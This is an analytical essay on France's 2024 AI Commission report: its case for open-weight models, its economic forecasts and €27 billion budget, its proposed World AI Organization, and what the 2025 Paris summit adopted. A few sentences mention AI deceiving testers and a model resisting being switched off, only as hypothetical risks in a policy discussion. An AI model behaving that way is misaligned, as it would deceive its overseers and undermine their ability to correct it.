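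The companies had become more cautious by then. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a comparable precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies acted under uncertainty, without having established that their models had reached a dangerous level of capability. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available in the trial, where the average benefit was modest. But the new protections included classifiers, which a company can enforce only while it runs the model itself. If the companies were right to want these protections, an equally capable model with public weights would have carried an additional risk.

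How soon that becomes a practical problem depends on how far open models trail closed ones, which has generally been months rather than years. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's time horizon doubled roughly every five months. At that pace, an open model eight months behind the best closed one would manage tasks about a third as long. The lag makes open models less dangerous than the best closed ones at any given time. It also gives governments some warning, since they can study a new ability in closed models before it becomes permanently available in open ones. But governments would need to use that time, and the Commission's plan included no measures that a worrying test result would trigger.

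The dispute over open models in cybersecurity continued in July 2026, when technology companies defended them in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued, as the Commission had, that open models could strengthen competition and help reduce risk. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejected their claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so he had an interest in the matter, as did most of the signatories. Fortune called security concerns about a rival such as China having advanced AI serious and legitimate, but doubted that banning open models would help.

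### Meta, Mistral and the letters of 2023

The chapter suited both Meta and Mistral. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want its models to become an operating system for other companies' products, like Google's Android for phones, and then make money from additional services. The licence for Llama 2 fits this interpretation, because it let small companies, but not Meta's largest competitors, build on the model. Mistral used open models to win attention and customers against much richer rivals. But two weeks before the Commission reported, it released its most capable model as a closed one, available only through its own online service and Microsoft's. The Commission's conclusion that open and closed models would coexist was compatible with both parts of Mistral's business.

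The chapter is also closer to LeCun's public position than the chapters on extinction are. Its opening answer repeats his main political argument, that control by a few companies is the danger. But several other Commission members shared this view. On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, LeCun, Mensch, O and the Commission's co-chair Bouverot signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, as did France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot.

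The signatories accepted that open models bring risks, but said that closed ones do too, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They wanted openness to support independent research, help regulators and lower the barriers for new companies. They called the idea that only tight control could prevent society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". At least four of the Commission's fifteen members, including one of its two leaders, took this position publicly by signing, about six weeks after the Commission began work. Five months later, the Commission made nearly the same case in its chapter.

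This doesn't mean that they were serving Meta or Mistral. The other signatories Mozilla lists include the security expert Bruce Schneier and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. But it does make the lack of an opponent on the Commission more serious, because an opponent might have noticed that the RAND study didn't compare open models with closed ones.

A second letter from that autumn is harder to defend. In early November 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a letter to President Biden criticising his executive order on AI for what it might do to open models. LeCun and Mensch were among the signatories. The firm led a large investment in Mistral the following month. The signatories answered the complaint that AI models are "black boxes", whose reasoning nobody can follow, by claiming that recent advances had "resolved this issue".

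Researchers could explain some small parts of how a large model works, but they could not generally tell from its weights why it gave an answer or what it would do next. By June 2024 two of the signatories, the programmer John Carmack and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, had conceded that the letter's claim was false, and Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter. LeCun and Mensch may not have read it closely either, and there is no evidence that they wrote the passage.

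The false claim made open models sound much safer than they were. If experts could read a model's intentions from its weights, publishing the weights would let anyone check for hidden dangers. As things stood, publication let people run more tests, which helps but may miss the kind of deception that worried Bengio. The Commission did not repeat the claim in its chapter and wrote, more sensibly, that proper inspection also requires tools and knowledge of how developers trained the model.

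### An older French preference

The French state favored open technology independently of LeCun, Mensch and Andreessen Horowitz. Macron had promoted open AI since 2018, and the state had treated open-source software as a way to build French and European sovereignty for at least a decade, according to Pouget.

This preference also made French officials suspicious of rules that American companies and governments justified as safety measures. Biden's order required cloud companies to report when foreigners used their computers to train powerful models. The Commission saw this as an attempt to slow foreign competitors, make economic espionage easier and strengthen American dominance. Pouget noted that the Commission seemed unimpressed that the order also required American AI companies to report. He thought France would have to convince other countries that it was not just protecting its own leading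 companies.

The preference for open models continued after the Commission. At a hearing on the Paris summit at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a speaker said that France was betting on open source and its talent to respond to the United States and China. At a hearing with Mistral in May 2026, the chair, Isabelle Rauch, told the company that many hopes rested on it. She said that it stood out because its model was open source and its main competitors all came from outside Europe (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

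Two months later, Mistral and Meta both signed the letter on American AI leadership, according to The State of AI, an AI news site. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the original signatories, although TechRadar reported that OpenAI later added its support. Mistral's signature is a little odd, because the letter calls for the United States to lead and France hoped Mistral would free it from American technology. Openness can serve both French independence and American influence, since a French company can build on free American weights but still relies on an American supplier for the next version.

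The Commission would therefore probably have supported open models even if LeCun had never joined it. Bouverot, one of its two co-chairs, had signed the same statement as LeCun. If LeCun did affect the chapter, he more likely did so through its finding that open models pose no significant additional risk. The Commission's concern for sovereignty gave it a reason to want this to be true, but judging the risk required technical knowledge, so members had reason to listen to LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released Llama.

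## The spending plan and the proposed World AI Organization

The Commission's plan would cost the state about €27 billion over five years, although it expected its support for open models to cost nothing. The Commission justified the expense with a forecast that AI could make the French economy €250 billion to €420 billion larger by 2034. It also wanted France to use the coming summit to found a World AI Organization that could set binding standards, which the Bletchley summit had not attempted.

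### Where the growth forecast came from

The Commission based its forecast on how electricity and digital technology had affected labour productivity, roughly what people produce in an hour of work.

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024), published three months after the report, gives the figures behind the Commission's range. Bunel had been one of the Commission's rapporteurs. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War and by 3.1% a year between 1921 and 1932, as factories switched to electricity. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1996 to 2007, as businesses adopted computers and the internet. The differences, 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points, are the top and bottom of the range.

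France expected its economy to grow by about 1.35% a year without AI. If GDP starts at about €2.7 trillion and grows by 2.15% a year instead, after ten years it is roughly €250 billion larger than it would be at 1.35%. At 2.65% a year, it is about €420 billion larger.

One advantage of this method is that it includes effects nobody could have calculated beforehand. Early electric factories still lined up their machines along a single rotating shaft, as water-powered mills had done. Productivity rose sharply only when each machine got its own motor and managers could rearrange the factory floor, which led to the assembly line. An economist in 1900 who added up the savings from cheaper power would have missed most of this gain.

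But both precedents are successes, and France largely missed the second. The Commission itself wrote that digital technologies had contributed to American growth while France "benefited little". The bottom of its range is therefore a good result by French standards, not a cautious forecast. The method also assumes that a single technology caused the whole acceleration. Aghion and Bunel left out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the effects of the war and reconstruction, but Europe was still rebuilding after 1920.

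The timing is also uncertain. Aghion and Bunel estimated that the gains from electricity took about thirty years to arrive. They counted thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which would bring AI's gains in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would put them in the 2050s. The Commission thought generative AI would spread faster than electricity because companies can adopt it much more easily, which seems plausible for office work.

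The Commission called the effect of automation temporary because a company can adopt a technology only once. If AI lets a call centre answer 25% more questions with the same staff, its productivity rises by 25% and then stays there. Once every company has made the change, growth returns to its old rate, although GDP remains higher than it would have been. Growth slowed after both earlier waves, to 1.4% a year in Europe and 1.0% in the United States, but the Great Depression and the 2008 financial crisis probably contributed a lot. Only AI's effect on the production of new ideas could raise growth permanently.

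### Acemoglu's lower estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a far lower estimate for the United States shortly after the Commission reported. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, started from individual tasks instead of historical parallels. His method multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain over ten years = E × P × S × L

E is the share of GDP from tasks AI could help with. P is the share of those tasks where using AI would pay for itself, S is the average saving in labour costs, and L is labour's share of the value these tasks produce. The result is a gain in total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Aghion and Bunel repeated the calculation with their own reading of the evidence.

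| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| E: tasks AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% |
| P: share where AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| S: saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| L: labour's share | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Each change looks moderate, but together they multiply the result by almost ten. In the final version of his paper, Acemoglu expected AI to raise American GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. A gain of that size in France would be worth roughly €30 billion to €45 billion.

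The biggest difference is in E. Acemoglu relied on a study that assessed whether a language model could greatly reduce the time each task takes. Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from a study of the human abilities that jobs require. That study measured a share of tasks, and they assumed that the share of GDP would be similar. With Acemoglu's figure for E and their own figures for the rest, their result would have been 0.23 points a year instead of 0.68.

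Aghion and Bunel had a better case on P, the share of the tasks for which AI is worthwhile. Acemoglu's 23% comes from research on computer vision at the prices of the time, and a ten-year forecast should not assume that prices stay the same. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing would get 22% cheaper each year, which would make AI worthwhile for about half of the tasks within a decade. For S, the productivity gain, they included an experiment that found a 55.8% gain for programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow.

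Acemoglu's formula also counts only savings on tasks, so it would have missed the gains from rearranging the factory floor. Most of the evidence on savings came from systems available in 2023 or earlier. AI can now complete much longer tasks, which is a reason to think his figures were too low, even if companies are slow to reorganise around the new systems.

Aghion and Bunel said their estimate of 0.68 points was of the same order of magnitude as the Commission's. The two are closer than they look because Aghion and Bunel's figure is for total factor productivity, while the Commission forecast labour productivity, which usually rises by more as companies also invest in equipment. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD working paper, estimates gains from AI of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 in labour productivity. By the same ratio, 0.68 points would become about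 one point, in the middle of the Commission's range.

Later OECD research suggests that France should expect smaller productivity gains than in the most favourable cases. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, projected that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, which specialise in finance and digital services and adopt AI widely. The projected gains were up to 50% smaller in several other G7 economies. The Commission's forecast is possible, but its upper end would require France to match the leading countries in the most optimistic scenario.

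### What the €27 billion would buy

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission put a cost on each of its 25 recommendations. Nine of them account for 97% of the money.

| Purpose | Cost over five years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| A European industry for AI chips | €7.7 billion | 28% |
| Digital systems for public services | €5.5 billion | 20% |
| Investment in digital companies and in modernising others | €3.6 billion | 13% |
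| Data and AI in healthcare | €3.0 billion | 11% |
| Use of AI across the economy | €2.6 billion | 9% |
| AI in higher and secondary education | €1.2 billion | 4% |
| Public research | €1.0 billion | 4% |
| AI tools for schools | €1.0 billion | 4% |
| Computing power | €1.0 billion | 4% |
| The other 16 recommendations | €0.8 billion | 3% |

The items add up to €27.4 billion, or nearly €5.5 billion a year. Aghion told members of parliament at an OPECST hearing that the plan would cost €5 billion a year, compared with about €3 billion over eight years under the existing strategy. He said this was 0.3% of public spending, which was already due to rise by more than €200 billion over five years, so the government could fund the plan without cuts by letting AI spending grow faster than other items. He argued that the resulting economic growth would later help repay the public debt.

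Whether the plan is worthwhile depends on how much growth it would cause, which the Commission did not estimate. Its forecast covers everything France might gain from AI, and French companies would adopt a good deal of AI without the plan, often from American suppliers. If the plan were responsible for a tenth of the lowest forecast, it would add €25 billion a year to GDP by 2034, nearly as much as its total cost. A tenth of the gain implied by Acemoglu's estimate would be only €3 billion to €4.5 billion a year. The plan could still be worthwhile in that case, but the case for it would be much less obvious.

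The €3.6 billion for companies was meant to attract private money. The Commission proposed a €10 billion "France & AI" fund, with €3 billion from the state and €7 billion from large companies, to back AI start-ups and help smaller businesses modernise. The Commission wanted investment in AI to at least triple. In 2022, venture capitalists invested $2.8 billion in AI in France and about 20 times as much, $56.8 billion, in the United States. The US economy is much larger than France's, but not 20 times larger.

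The chip money looks like the riskiest part of the plan. Nvidia, an American company, had a near-monopoly on designing some of the most important AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan held 85% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced ones. The Commission thought public money would not be enough to challenge them directly, so it wanted Europe to make chips for running finished models and for putting AI into everyday devices. Both markets were still growing, and no company was yet as dominant in them.

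### €15 million for evaluation

Evaluating AI systems would get €15 million over the five years. This is about 0.06% of the total, or one euro in every 1,800.

The comparison is weak evidence of how much the Commission cared about risk. A chip industry needs expensive factories, whereas evaluators mostly need salaries and computer time, so nobody could sensibly spend €7.7 billion on testing. Companies would also pay for some audits themselves, and the European Union was setting up an AI Office to supervise general-purpose models.

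The amount is more worrying than the percentage. Three million euros a year would employ about 30 specialists at €100,000 each, with nothing left for computers. The money also had to support evaluation of every kind, from medical devices to recruitment software, and help the bodies that check whether products comply with the EU's AI Act. Only part of it could go to testing the most advanced models, although the Commission had called such testing "essential" in its chapter on whether to fear AI.

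American rules used the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which models companies had to report. The Commission considered this a poor measure of a model's abilities, because a developer can stay under the limit by training a model in pieces, or exceed it merely by refining an existing model. The objection is reasonable, but a government that distrusts such thresholds will have to rely more on testing what models can do.

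### One French authority or many

The Commission wanted existing regulators, rather than a single "AI Safety Office", to apply the AI Act and share capacity for testing. An X-ray machine that contains AI is still a medical device, and a health regulator already knows what can go wrong with one. The Commission also thought relying on one body would make the French system less resilient.

Two months earlier, the Institut Montaigne had instead proposed that France create an AI evaluation centre in 2024, bringing together the people and organisations already working on the subject, and later turn it into a French AI authority by law. The authority would test the performance and risks of the most advanced systems, help companies manage those risks and guide them through the European rules. Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, and the think tank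 considered France late.

The think tank argued that evaluation is useful with or without strict rules. Testing helps officials keep existing rules up to date with the technology, and where there are no rules, it at least lets the government step in when it finds an unacceptable risk. The think tank also considered AI agents, systems that have goals and can use tools such as search engines, programming software or remotely controlled laboratories.

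The two proposals suit different problems. The Commission's approach works well for the X-ray machine but less well for a general-purpose model that might help someone break into computers, because that danger exists before anyone puts the model into a product and is not confined to one market. A bank regulator and a health regulator could each assume the other was dealing with it.

France could have combined the Commission's approach with the Institut Montaigne's by leaving products to the existing regulators and having one centre test the most advanced models. The Commission rejected a single body for the "entire implementation" of the AI Act, a broader job than the Institut Montaigne's first step. The shared testing capacity that the Commission called for could have grown into such a centre, although €15 million would not have funded much of its work.

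### The World AI Organization

The Commission wanted a single international body for AI. It counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI, most with French participation. In its view, they produced analyses, declarations and recommendations but nothing binding, and none had enough money or legitimacy to govern AI effectively.

The Commission therefore proposed that countries found a World AI Organization by treaty. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the places. The other half would go to individuals from four "colleges": researchers, private organisations working in the general interest, companies, and "territories", a term it did not explain. If the four colleges were the same size, companies would hold an eighth of the places.

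The Organization would have three tasks:

1. It would set binding standards for AI systems, including standards for how to audit them.
2. It would assess the scientific evidence on how AI was developing and what effects it had, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
3. It would decide priorities for projects that benefit the whole world, such as AI tools for environmental policy.

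All the representatives would meet in a general assembly, and an executive of at most ten people would run the Organization. The Commission suggested giving the work on standards to a specialised, highly autonomous body with strong guarantees of impartiality.

The Commission rejected the model of air transport, where airlines have their own association and governments have a separate one under the United Nations. It feared that a few AI companies would dominate an industry body. A purely governmental organisation would leave out the private companies and researchers, who do most of the work on AI and know most about it.

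Under the compromise, states would pay half of the Organization's costs and the other members would pay the rest. Large companies have by far the most money among those other members, so they could end up paying much of their regulator's budget. An autonomous standards body would help protect against this weakness, but only if the companies could not threaten its funding.

The proposal's largest gap was enforcement, because the Commission described no inspectors with a right of entry and no penalties for breaking a standard. Presumably each member state would enforce the standards through its own laws, which would do little about a model developed in a country that had not joined. The Commission suggested starting with a coalition of like-minded countries, but also hoped that France could be a "point of equilibrium" between the United States and China. Such a coalition would be much easier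 to assemble than one that included both powers, but without them it would not cover most of the leading developers.

The Commission wanted the summit, then planned for late 2024 or early 2025, to lay the foundations for the World AI Organization. SCAI's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), a notice from the Sorbonne's AI centre, lists the diplomatic initiative among the Commission's seven priorities, and Bouverot gave parliament the same list. By January 2025, others were asking for a looser arrangement. Ifri (2025), a French institute for international relations, called the summit an unprecedented opportunity to agree on a "shared vision" of AI governance and wanted a flexible framework that could adapt to technical progress. The summit launched a public-interest AI fund but did not found a world regulator.

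### The fund, the 1% pledge and the summit agenda

The Commission had proposed a fund with about €500 million a year to spend on free and open AI services, independent research and innovations in fields such as health and the environment. It would be separate from the World AI Organization, partly so that the body writing the rules would not also hand out grants, and partly because donors would pay for the fund while members paid for the Organization. The French budget included €300 million over five years for the whole diplomatic initiative. Even if all of that had gone to the fund, France would have covered only 12% of its costs.

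The "1% AI" pledge of computing power for developing countries would have been substantial despite the small percentage, because of the scale of American spending. According to the Commission, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon bought 400,000 AI chips between them in 2023, while European companies bought a few thousand. One percent of the American purchases would be 4,000 chips, similar to the European total. The Commission did not say whether the computing power would be free, or who in the developing countries would decide how to use it.

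It also suggested four directions for cooperation at the summit:

- **AI for the common good:** the 1% pledge was its main example.
- **Innovation and an open ecosystem:** countries would pay for shared resources, especially data, and exchange good practice in competition policy.
- **The future of work:** France would lead an international study of how AI affects jobs, and start a discussion about the people who train AI systems by giving them feedback.
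- **Safe and secure AI:** countries would agree on common standards and methods of evaluation.

Under the last heading, the Commission wanted rules that protect users and create the trust AI businesses need. It did not take up the idea of presuming the most capable models dangerous until their developers showed otherwise, which participants at Bletchley had left for later summits. Bletchley had been almost entirely about safety, but safety was only one of the four subjects on this agenda, and the discussion of it was mostly about preventing countries from adopting incompatible rules.

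### Why it wanted a strong regulator

The Commission set extinction risk aside, but it wanted a regulator with more legal power than anything the Bletchley summit had produced. Most of its reasons had nothing to do with extinction. People need to know whether a medical AI is reliable or a recruitment system is biased, and a company selling either would rather meet one international standard than different rules in every country. The Commission also wrote that standards give concrete form to a society's values, so companies should not be the only ones to write them.

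Sovereignty was another reason. France could not match American spending on AI, but in an international organisation it would have a vote on rules that American companies also had to follow. This may also explain why French opinion accepted binding rules more readily at world level than at European level. A European rule might burden Mistral more than its American competitors, whereas a world rule would in theory burden them all. Proposing a treaty also commits a country to very little at first, because the treaty binds nobody until other countries agree.

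The Commission wrote that talk of existential risk had prevailed at the British summit, while France had recognised the risks of AI but also stressed its benefits. It thought France's position could help countries converge, and it argued for putting the World AI Organization's headquarters in France.

The World AI Organization's strong legal powers would not necessarily have made it strict about extreme risks. It could have spent years writing binding standards for recruitment software without examining whether a model might resist being switched off. But it would also have had a scientific panel, and if that panel had found evidence of such a danger, the organisation could have responded with binding rules. Bengio's side of the dispute could have supported it for that reason alone.

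LeCun could probably have supported the World AI Organization as well. He had told the US Senate that governments should agree on common standards, though he objected to rules for research and development. The Commission wrote of standards for "AI systems" without saying whether they would apply to models still in development. Members could therefore agree on the Organization without settling the point on which LeCun and Bengio were most likely to disagree.

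## From the report to the Paris summit, March 2024 to February 2025

President Macron did not give the Commission the money it had asked for, but he put one of its co-chairs, Anne Bouverot, in charge of the summit. He appointed her in March 2024, the month she handed him the report, according to AFNU (2025), a French association that supports the United Nations. Eleven months later, the summit's programme followed the Commission's advice quite closely, but its results followed it much less. France launched a public-interest fund whose budget, on paper, was almost exactly what the Commission had suggested. France did not found a World AI Organization, and the countries at the summit did not agree on any binding standards.

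### The reception of the report

The Commission had nobody to carry out its plan. At the OPECST hearing on 26 March 2024, the deputy Pierre Henriet asked how its recommendations would become policy. Bouverot asked in return whether parliament could help the Commission follow up its work, perhaps every six months. Aghion hoped AI would become a matter of national unity, like defence, so that policy would survive changes of government. Senator Christine Lavarde replied that the Commission could also look into what became of its report.

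Aghion was right to worry about continuity. Borne had left office in January 2024, before the Commission finished, and by the summit François Bayrou was her third successor. Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024. Four members of parliament were then preparing a report on AI for OPECST, and one of them, Huguette Tiegna, lost her seat before she could sign it, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024).

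The other three, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024), published *ChatGPT, et après ?* that November. They thought it unlikely that the state would find the €27 billion the Commission wanted. By then Macron had announced €400 million for nine centres of excellence, which were to raise the number of people trained in AI from 40,000 to 100,000 a year. The €400 million was about 1.5% of the Commission's budget, or a third of what it had wanted for AI in higher and secondary education alone. The three members of parliament suggested starting with something cheaper, renewing a programme that had helped industrial companies build trustworthy AI at a cost of €3.75 million a year.

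They also complained that nobody was really in charge of the national strategy, which changed with the president's announcements. The national coordinator had little authority, and the post was repeatedly vacant. This helps explain why a report with 25 costed recommendations had so little effect on the budget. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes the government as still examining the recommendations. French officials expected public investment in AI to reach €4 billion by the end of the existing national investment plan, less than the Commission wanted to spend in a single year.

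Private money was easier to find. In May 2024, at Choose France, an annual event for foreign investors, companies promised €7 billion for AI computing in France, according to ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024* (2024). Macron again turned to private investors at the summit, on a much larger scale.

Some of the Commission's cheaper ideas also made progress. By March 2025 the digital minister, Clara Chappaz, was telling deputies that the "AI cafés" it had recommended were already part of government policy.

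### How "safety" became "action"

Britain had called its event the AI Safety Summit, and France called its own the AI Action Summit. South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the name of its May 2024 summit and added innovation and inclusion as main subjects, as Pouget noted. The change in emphasis therefore cannot be entirely due to the Commission, or even to France.

Bouverot explained the French choice to deputies on 5 February 2025, five days before the summit. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde sur le sommet de Paris pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), she wanted to make the subject more concrete, using examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also stated an economic aim, which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI through open source and French talent. She told the deputies that people who try AI come to see it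 as a practical tool rather than science fiction.

Macron set five themes for the summit: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. A contact group worked on each theme from the summer of 2024. The Commission's four directions for the summit and its separate proposal for a World AI Organization cover all of these except culture, which the Commission had discussed at length elsewhere in its report.

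The match is close, but some of it would probably have happened anyway, because any government planning a broad conference on AI in 2024 would have considered jobs and innovation. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence already had working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The theme of public-interest AI was more distinctive and had a clear link to the Commission.

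Macron chose Martin Tisné, a member of the Commission, as the summit's envoy for that theme. The chief organiser also came from the Commission, but the envoys for the other four themes did not. Of those themes, trust and governance were the closest to the dispute over extreme risk. Macron gave trust to Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency, and governance to Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs.

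The organisers also consulted the public online. The report of the consultation, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, is dated 21 November 2024. Participants suggested ways to make AI an opportunity for everyone and to prevent abusive uses. Their answers came several months after the contact groups had started work, too late to determine the themes, although they may have influenced individual projects.

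### What members of parliament wanted from the summit

The parliamentary technology office, OPECST, made five proposals for Paris:

1. Participants should formally adopt a broad approach to AI and give up one focused exclusively on risks. Education and digital sovereignty should join the five themes.
2. A single international organisation, the United Nations, should be responsible for the global governance of AI.
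3. Countries should begin work on global regulation of the whole AI industry, from chips to applications, drawing on the work of the OECD and the European Union.
4. France should announce a programme of cooperation on AI with countries such as Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands.
5. Parliament should have a larger part in organising the summit, with a deputy and a senator on its steering committee.

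The first proposal largely described what France was already doing. The second was incompatible with the World AI Organization the Commission had designed. The Commission wanted companies and researchers to have seats and votes, while Sabatou and colleagues considered the United Nations the only organisation with full legitimacy. Both groups thought there were too many international initiatives on AI. The Commission had counted at least fifty. The members of parliament had counted about ten, presumably because they included only proposals for governing AI.

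The three also gave existential risk a few lines. They called AI that surpasses humans an uncertain hypothesis with fragile scientific foundations. They chose Elon Musk to represent people who feared extinction and LeCun to represent people who did not. LeCun thought current AI had no common sense and no real ability to act on its own. Narassiguin told her colleagues that people who fear existential risk often favour transhumanist solutions, such as Musk's idea of merging humans with machines.

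This was a poor account of the dispute. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had all signed the extinction statement, and none of them was known for advocating that humans merge with computers. Bengio wanted stricter regulation and more safety research, which a member of parliament could support without accepting Musk's ideas about the human brain. LeCun had helped to write the Commission's report, and eight months later OPECST's members were presenting him as the scientific authority on one side of the question, with Musk, a businessman, on the other. This is some of the clearest evidence of LeCun's influence on French politicians, but that influence came from his reputation and public statements, not from anything he is known to have done on the Commission.

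### LeCun and Meta around the summit

The parliamentary records of the summit's preparation list no official role for LeCun. In the days before the leaders met, he spoke at a scientific conference on the Saclay plateau, south of Paris, one of about a hundred events linked to the summit. In his talk, "The Shape of AI to Come", he again argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence and that the AI systems people relied on should be open.

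At the Korean summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral and LeCun's employer, Meta, promised that by the summit in France they would publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the leaders arrived. The company promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and to stop developing one that would uniquely enable such an attack, unless it could reduce the risk. Mistral had not published a framework by the summit.

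Meta's promise was voluntary, and Meta would judge its own models. Still, it had now adopted the kind of pre-release test that the Commission's chapter on open models had left out. This fits LeCun's 2023 statement to the US Senate that not every model should be open. It also weakens the idea that taking catastrophic risk seriously was incompatible with supporting open models, since the largest company to release them was now doing both, at least in its stated policy.

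### What came of the proposals

The table compares the Commission's main proposals with what France and its partners had announced by the end of the summit.

| The Commission's proposal | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A public-interest fund with €500 million a year | Current AI, a foundation with $400 million at first and a target of $2.5 billion over five years | Adopted in changed form |
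| An international strategy for open models | Support for open models in the summit declaration, and funding for open tools | Adopted |
| An international study of AI and jobs | A summit theme and a planned network of observatories on AI and work | Adopted in changed form |
| Openness about AI's environmental effects, and models that use less energy | A Coalition for Sustainable AI | Adopted in changed form |
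| 1% of new computing power for developing countries | No such pledge among the main announcements | Not found |
| A World AI Organization | None founded | Dropped |
| Binding standards for AI systems | A voluntary declaration | Dropped |
| More capacity to evaluate AI, shared among existing bodies | A national institute that links existing bodies | Adopted in changed form |
| Easier conditions for building data centres | 35 sites and €109 billion in private pledges | Adopted in changed form |
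| About €5 billion a year of public money | No public budget on that scale | Dropped |

The fund is the most convincing case of the Commission's influence. The Commission proposed €500 million a year, which would have come to €2.5 billion over five years. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reported that Current AI planned to raise $2.5 billion over five years, and Bruno Fuchs, who chaired the hearing with Bouverot, gave the same figure in euros. Both were round numbers, so the match could be a coincidence. But Tisné had sat on the Commission, and he led AI Collaborative, the philanthropic group that helped to set up the foundation. He may have brought the idea to the Commission, in which case the idea for the fund predated the report.

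The initial $400 million was less than the Commission had wanted for a single year. It came from France, several other governments, AI Collaborative and other philanthropies, and companies including Google and Salesforce. The foundation would pay for high-quality data and open tools that anyone could use. Google's participation is a little awkward, because one purpose of such a fund is to reduce dependence on companies like Google.

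The Commission had paid less attention to the environment. At the OPECST hearing in March 2024, Bouverot regretted that it had not been able to treat the subject better, and Aghion thought AI and the environment probably needed a report of their own. A year later, Bouverot opened the summit by telling delegates that AI was on an unsustainable path. France launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI with the UN's environment and telecommunications agencies, and 11 countries and 37 technology companies joined. The report probably had little influence on this work, since Bouverot seems to have used the summit to make up for the Commission's neglect of the environment.

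The French government largely followed the Commission's advice on evaluation. At the end of January 2025 it created INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. INESIA brought together existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the national testing laboratory, but was not a new legal entity or a regulator. The Institut Montaigne had wanted a French authority with its own powers. INESIA gave France a counterpart in name to the British and American institutes, while the existing organisations continued to do most of the work.

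### Who pledged the €109 billion

Macron's largest announcement was €109 billion of investment in AI in France. Chappaz confirmed in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Clara Chappaz* (2025) that the money was private, and it was mainly for data centres and other AI infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates was expected to finance a very large data-centre campus costing €30 billion to €50 billion, and Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, pledged another €20 billion. Together they accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the total.

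The sum was about four times the cost of the Commission's five-year plan, but the two are hard to compare. A data centre does little directly for the schools, hospitals and public services that the Commission also wanted to fund. Investors could also change their minds, and much of what they spent would go on American chips.

The government closely followed the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's advice to attract computing centres with simpler procedures and guaranteed public use. Business France, the government's agency for promoting foreign investment, published a brochure for investors announcing 35 suitable sites, some of which could supply a project with up to one gigawatt of power, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Macron told investors that France's nuclear power stations could provide the electricity.

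Whether the investment increased French sovereignty depends on what sovereignty means. A data centre in France is subject to French law, and French researchers might rent time on its computers. But if a foreign investor owns the building and an American company designed the chips, France still depends on both. The Commission had accepted that full self-sufficiency was an illusion, so it could have welcomed the investment while worrying about who controlled it.

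If investors had followed the 1% pledge and given developing countries 1% of what they bought with the €109 billion, the gift would have been worth about €1.1 billion, more than twice Current AI's initial endowment.

Chappaz described the private investment as part of a third phase of France's national AI strategy. Macron announced that phase at the summit, nearly a year after the Commission had delivered a detailed budget. The government settled the phase's outline only in the following months, according to the Cour des comptes (2025), France's national audit office.

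### The International AI Safety Report

The summit also had to deal with the *International AI Safety Report*, which France had not designed. Bengio and about 100 experts published it on 29 January 2025. The British government had commissioned it after Bletchley, and thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD had each nominated someone to an advisory panel. Bengio's team had published an interim version before the Korean summit.

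The international experts reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI and sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, much the same three groups the Commission had used. Both counted disruption of the labour market and dependence on a few companies as systemic risks. But the experts treated loss of control as a malfunction, whereas the Commission had put existential threats among the systemic risks. The experts' classification makes the danger easier to study, because researchers can ask how a particular system might fail, such as whether it deceives the people testing it.

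The experts agreed with the Commission that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. Unlike the Commission, they also described the disagreement about later systems. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. A reader could still agree with LeCun, but would also know what Bengio was worried about.

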